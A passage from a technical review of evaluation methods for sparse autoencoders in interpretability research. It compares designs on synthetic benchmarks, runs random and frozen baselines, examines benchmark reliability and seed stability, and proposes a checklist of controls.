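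An MCC of 0.84 is better than it looks, because even a 4,096-column decoder that Chanin trained on the true activations, which made detection perfect, scored only about 0.87. The oracle's columns would score 1, but training for reconstruction tilts a narrow dictionary away from them because 12,288 features have no column of their own.

The 0.97 may partly reflect luck and quirks of the data. One commenter warned that trying many ideas against a single benchmark selects for both, and Chanin suspects that some of this happened. Tests on language models were inconclusive, and the second pass at a weight of 0.3 seemed to break on them. Another commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 on the same task with a different method, which switches off any active latent whose removal would not hurt the reconstruction. This removed about a third of the active latents, so spurious activations were probably a large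 part of the original problem.

### A test that most designs failed

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler data, with 3,200 independent features that have random directions in only 100 dimensions. Every feature has a density of 0.00625 in one version of the data, while densities range from about 0.06 down to 3 in a million in the other. Both versions have about 20 active features per input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. The table uses the paper's cosine threshold of 0.8 for recovery.

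| Design | Constant density | Varied densities |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 3 features | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 1 feature | 7 to 9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU nevertheless explained about 67% of the variance at constant density and 71% at varied densities.

The data are harder than SynthSAEBench in two ways. First, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in a typical readout is about √20/√100 = 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with about √34/√768 = 0.21 on SynthSAEBench. Second, in the version with varied densities, about half of the features are rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench.

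The 9% also understates how many feature occurrences the recovered features cover, because almost all of them were among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent 9%, they would have densities above about 0.025 and account for some 60% of all feature occurrences. By the same calculation, TopK's 43% would cover nearly 99% of occurrences. The percentage of features recovered is what matters to someone looking for rare concepts, but anyone reporting it should also give the percentage of occurrences covered.

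The result at constant density is harder to explain. The number of active features varies little there (about two thirds of inputs have between 16 and 24), so TopK and BatchTopK should select much the same latents. A drop from nearly 3,200 recovered features to 3 looks more like a training failure than a limit of BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler selection may be more stable on such data. They regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified setting because, on a language model, a TopK SAE with partly frozen random weights did about as well as a trained one.

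### Why the two teams disagree

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes the best match for each direction and allows several directions to share the same match.

| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
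| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK also performed best on correlated, hierarchical data, which makes it less likely that its earlier success was an artefact of simple data. Reconstruction and recovery scores put the designs in almost the same order here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the two measures diverged.

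| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Designs only this team tested | L1, matching pursuit | TopK |
| Width | 4,096 | not reported |
| L0 (true value 34) | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Direction score | MCC | MMCS |
| Detection score | F1 | none |
| Matryoshka groups end at | 3%, 12.5%, 50% and 100% of latents | 50%, 80% and 100%, if unchanged from the simpler test |
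| Training inputs | 200 million | not reported |
| Seeds | 5 | not reported |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso never tested plain TopK, so its first place here doesn't contradict their results. The Matryoshka result does conflict with theirs. At k = 20, Matryoshka trails BatchTopK by only 0.013, which could be noise between seeds. The gap is much larger at k = 100, but that is three times the true L0, where latents can mix features for other reasons. Group sizes may also matter. If the first group contains half of all latents, many parent and child features share it, and the nested loss does little to keep them apart.

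None of this explains why BatchTopK's MMCS was only 0.322. All the SAEs that Chanin trained with the benchmark's recommended settings, including BatchTopK, had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79. The different metric can't account for the gap. If MMCS is averaged over latents, it can't be lower than MCC for an SAE of this width, because a latent's best match is at least as good as its assigned partner. If MMCS is averaged over all 16,384 features, 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.5, and only if each blended four features equally, so TopK's 0.825 would require a much wider SAE. Either way, the two teams' SAEs must have differed in width or in how well they were trained.

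The reconstruction figures suggest a problem with training. With the TopK SAE's weights, a BatchTopK SAE should reconstruct about as well or slightly better, because it can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on complex ones. But the trained BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 90%. This gap would be consistent with hyperparameters that suited TopK and left the other designs in a poor solution, though this explanation is an inference. Differences in learning rate or in the number of dead latents would each fit it.

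I would therefore not read either ranking as a general ranking of designs.

An experiment needing fairly little compute could settle most of the dispute. It would train TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values of 25 and 35, tune the learning rate separately for each design, try both sets of group sizes, and report MCC and F1 over five seeds.

### Whether matched latents do anything

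Beyond direction and detection, Bal tested whether matched latents have the expected effect on a model's output. The model was a toy network with 8 hidden dimensions and 32 features of density 0.05. It represented 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its hidden layer, each with 128 latents, one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. Bal then paired each feature with the latent whose decoder column had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it.

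Each pair then went through three tests:

1. Present inputs that contain only this feature, and count how often the latent fires.
2. Knock out the latent on those inputs. Divide the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs.
3. Present inputs without the feature, force the latent on, and compute the same kind of ratio for the rise in the feature's output (steering).

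The 17 of 22 latents mentioned earlier that never fired belonged to the poor SAE in a first set of runs. The paper's abstract says they had passed the usual threshold for recovery, a cosine similarity of 0.90. Most of them can't have passed, because SAEs with k = 13 recovered only about 11% of the features by this standard, which is two or three of the 22. The paper's text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

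A second, fully repeatable run gives more usable numbers:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, latent never fires for the feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median knock-out ratio | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering ratio | 38 | 17 |

Most matched latents therefore had a specific effect. The SAE with k = 13 was also far less degraded than before, so the two runs hardly test the same thing.

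All five latents were silent for the same reason: the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for their shared axis. If we ignore sign, that latent matched both features almost perfectly, but it fired for only one of them. Forcing it to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, raised the other feature's output, with ratios of 143 to 310. The latent therefore can't be used to detect the second feature, but it works well for steering it.

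Scoring with signed similarities would have counted the second feature as missing from the start. Checking whether the latents fire would also have caught all five cases, with almost no extra work. The knock-out and steering tests add information about latents that do fire, but the evidence comes from one small model and one seed per SAE, with features tested only in isolation.

### A table to fill in

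The baseline below is a BatchTopK SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, trained on SynthSAEBench. Each trained row changes one factor, and each cell should hold a mean and standard deviation over five seeds. The seven trained rows need 35 runs, or roughly 12 hours on one H100. The control rows already contain the expected values.

| SAE | L0 on fresh data | Live latents | Variance explained | MCC | Uniqueness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
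|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | | | | | | |
| Nested loss added | | | | | | | | |
| TopK instead of BatchTopK | | | | | | | | |
| No auxiliary loss | | | | | | | | |
| L0 of 35 | | | | | | | | |
| 8,192 latents | | | | | | | | |
| Data without correlations or trees | | | | | | | | |
| Control: shuffled decoder | as baseline | as baseline | | as baseline | as baseline | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
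| Control: oracle | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before crediting a difference to the factor in its row, it is worth ruling out other causes:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| One SAE has not finished training | double the number of inputs for a few runs |
| The learning rate suits one design better | try three learning rates for each design |
| L0 drifts after training | measure it on fresh data, with the threshold used after training |
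| One design has more dead latents | count them, and give every design a suitable auxiliary loss |
| The best L0 differs between designs | compare whole curves, and each design at its own best L0 |
| Scores average over different things | state whether the average covers latents, all features or only the most frequent ones |
| One latent gets credit for several features | report uniqueness and use signed similarities |
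| Settings fit one dataset | repeat the final comparison on data that played no part in choosing them |

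## Checking the result on a real language model

A new SAE design may score higher on a language model because its latents are cleaner. It may also score higher because the test is easy to pass, the text itself has structure, or one training run was lucky. Each of these alternatives needs its own control.

### SAEs with random parts

One control is to train an SAE that can't learn part of what it is supposed to learn. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

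- The frozen-decoder SAE keeps random decoder columns. Its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire and how strongly.
- The frozen-encoder SAE keeps random encoder rows, so each latent responds to a random direction. Training can still adjust the thresholds and what each latent adds to the reconstruction.
- The soft-frozen SAE can change its decoder columns, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Its encoder learns freely.

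The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

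In a single run, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90. (The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the baseline.) The summary's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs combines results from two different baselines. The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, while the editing and reconstruction figures come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure.

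The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction lets each column turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random column starts almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises their similarity to about 0.6. The SAE can therefore learn rough versions of features, but not exact ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and the table's second column shows the same calculation for each.

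| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a chosen feature | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Editing works almost as well even when no column can point close to a feature. One likely reason is that the editing test involves learning which latents to change and may change many at once, so no single latent has to match a concept.

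The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test could therefore hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones on that layer.

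Trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well. Still, the baselines show that an SAE can get most of each score without accurate directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs.

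Someone testing a new design should therefore freeze the decoder in both the old design and the new one. If the new design raises probing accuracy by 0.02 whether the decoders are trained or frozen, better decoder directions probably aren't the reason.

### SAEs on random transformers

A frozen SAE still gets its activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations and had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE.

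In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions predicted activations about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest, with 70 million, the trained version scored higher. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the random transformers' earlier scores depended on consistent information about which token was in the input.

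That information may be enough for a good score. An SAE on a random transformer can learn a latent for the word "nature", and "fires on the word nature" is an easy description to get right. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

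Bricken and colleagues had tried a random one-layer model in 2023. They too found many single-token latents, along with others they could not interpret, but their interpretability scores did differ between the random model and the trained one. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the new results valid but partly a product of the scoring pipeline. This is compatible with the conclusion of Heap and colleagues that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned anything from training, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing.

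The same control works for comparing SAE designs. If a new penalty improves descriptions just as much on a randomised copy of the language model, the improvement does not depend on anything the model learned. Reporting token entropy next to the score also shows whether a design scores higher because it produces more single-token latents. Such latents may well be monosemantic, but having more of them is a poor reason to prefer an SAE if the aim is to find abstract concepts.

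### Which benchmarks are reliable

Chanin tested the benchmarks themselves by scoring the same SAE five times, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the known features on synthetic data. The synthetic test used the 35 trained SAEs, the degraded controls and the perfect oracle described earlier. In the table, the smallest reliable difference is how far apart two single scores must be before rescoring noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The last column gives the rank correlation with the MCC across the synthetic SAEs, for features that those SAEs had room to represent.

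| Benchmark | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with the MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.70, from a synthetic version |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.035 | the same synthetic version |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | not testable on synthetic data |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | not testable on synthetic data |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.031 with 10 latents removed | 0.65 with 10 removed, −0.64 with 500 |
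| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.083 with 50 latents removed | −0.03 with 10 removed, 0.60 with 500 |

Sparse probing passed, most clearly with the larger set of datasets. Using few latents per probe is best, because with 16 latents nearly every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 on single synthetic features, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The last two benchmarks, which remove latents and test classifiers, failed. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark. Their failure weakens some of the earlier evidence about activation functions, because they are two of the four concept-separation tests on which ReLU SAEs came last. The results for absorption and causal editing are unaffected.

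Automated interpretability and causal editing gave repeatable scores, but nobody has checked either method against known features, so we don't know whether the scores are accurate.

Even the better benchmarks are unreliable for comparing SAEs with small design differences. Chanin computed 34 measures for the four similar SAEs mentioned earlier, all Matryoshka variants trained with three seeds each. Differences between the variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven measures: four of reconstruction, large-set probing with one and with five latents, and causal editing. The benchmarks' rankings of these SAEs also barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs of very different design. A researcher who picks the benchmark after seeing the results could therefore find support for almost any variant.

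SAE scores vary between training seeds as well as between repeated scorings of the same SAE. In Chanin's test, repeated causal editing scores for a single SAE had a standard deviation of 0.001, while the SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues varied by 0.049 between seeds. A gap of 0.004 can therefore show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better.

### How much depends on the seed

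Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

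Overlap between seeds fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report it routinely. If every run gives different latents, other researchers can't reuse the descriptions or replicate findings about single latents. They measure consistency by the MCC between two SAEs, and they reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language model activations.

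This is closer to 42% than it looks. If half of the latents matched at 0.97 and the other half at 0.63, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If every input is a combination of at most k directions, and no two such combinations give the same vector, then enough data determine the directions up to order and scale. For their small synthetic test, with 16 features and k = 3, the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 suitable examples. TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true features from only 50,000 examples, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For an SAE with thousands of latents, the required number is impractically large, and real activations never fit the model exactly.

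### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A latent that doesn't reappear in other SAEs may be noise, or it may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same part of activation space. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a decoder column whose cosine similarity to the latent's own is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

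Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their less frequent firing, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Yet the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to show how this can happen. They gave 80 features their own directions in 32 dimensions and placed another 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 matched almost perfectly across seeds. A latent in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. An SAE can cover a plane with a handful of directions, and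 rotating them all slightly within the plane barely changes the reconstruction, so their final positions depend on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the instability in GPT-2 has this cause. The unstable latents there spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, which is hundreds of dimensions rather than the two of a plane. The stable latents spread over 80%, but part of that gap may be because there were about five times as many stable latents.

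In one test, stability did distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, while automated descriptions did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received accurate descriptions.

### More training data

In the main GPT-2 setting, more training data reduced seed dependence but did not remove it. The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

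*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and one-latent probing at the smaller budgets were close to the full-data values, and description scores showed no consistent trend, but the latents kept changing with more data. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-2B latents that had a match in the full-data SAE by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

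| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A benchmark score that has stopped improving is therefore no sign that the latents have settled.

Two details make the exact percentages uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true, and training for fewer steps may explain part of the low agreement. In two of their three examples, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs trained from separate seeds would probably agree even less.

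Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to lie far apart in activation space. The spread-out samples gave better descriptions in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. This is another reason to train competing designs on the same activations.

### Repeatable is not the same as monosemantic

If agreement between seeds measured monosemanticity, the old ReLU design would be the one to choose. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2:

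| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs were by far the most repeatable across seeds, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they had the most absorption. These findings can both be true because absorption lowers the L1 penalty in every run, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same "starts with S" latent with the same gaps. Lowering k also makes TopK SAEs more repeatable, but too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated features. Choosing settings by seed agreement alone could therefore favour absorption and mixed latents.

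A latent can also stand for one concept without reappearing when an SAE is trained with a different seed. Suppose a model has 40,000 equally useful rare features and an SAE has room for 10,000 of them. Two SAEs that each learned a random 10,000 perfectly would share only about a quarter of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found possible cases of this kind. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared with more seeds had better descriptions.

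Two latents can point in nearly the same direction and still affect the model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on image models by ablating a latent and, separately, its match from another seed. The two ablations changed the output in similar ways for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and width. For SAEs with random decoders, the figure was 0%.

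Li's formula for the mismatch at the layer itself shows why direction alone is not enough:

mismatch = 1 + r² − 2rcs

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder columns, s is the similarity of the two latents' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li accepts a mismatch of up to 0.25. Two equally strong latents with c = 0.95 and s = 0.8 have a mismatch of 0.48, so they fail even though their decoder columns point in almost the same direction. At the common threshold of c = 0.7, the mismatch is at least 0.51 even with s = 1.

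### A minimum set of checks

The following checks are a reasonable minimum for claiming that a design factor improved monosemanticity, though no study has tested them as a set. Only the search for second meanings tests monosemanticity directly. The rest rule out other explanations for a better score. The checks require training 22 SAEs for one layer of one model, which would take about 11 days on one A100 GPU at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed.

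1. **Choose the measures before training.** Include one-latent probing on the large set of datasets and a test of absorption. Leave out spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.
2. **Train both designs with five seeds each,** matching width, L0 and activations as on synthetic data.
3. **Freeze the decoder in both designs,** with three seeds each. A claim about better directions needs a gain that largely disappears when the directions are random.
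4. **Train both designs on a randomised copy of the language model,** again with three seeds each. Compare description scores and token entropy with those from the trained model.
5. **Look for second meanings.** Draw about 390 live latents from each design, spread over the seeds. This is enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share with one meaning. Show judges examples of weak, medium and strong activation without naming the design, and ask whether a single concept covers them all.
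6. **Knock out a sample of latents** and check that the model's output changes in the way their descriptions predict.
7. **Report agreement between seeds** for both encoder and decoder. If it falls, find out whether the new latents are noise, rare concepts or different slices of a shared subspace. If it rises, check that absorption and mixing have not risen with it.
8. **Repeat the main comparison on another layer and another language model,** with settings fixed in advance.
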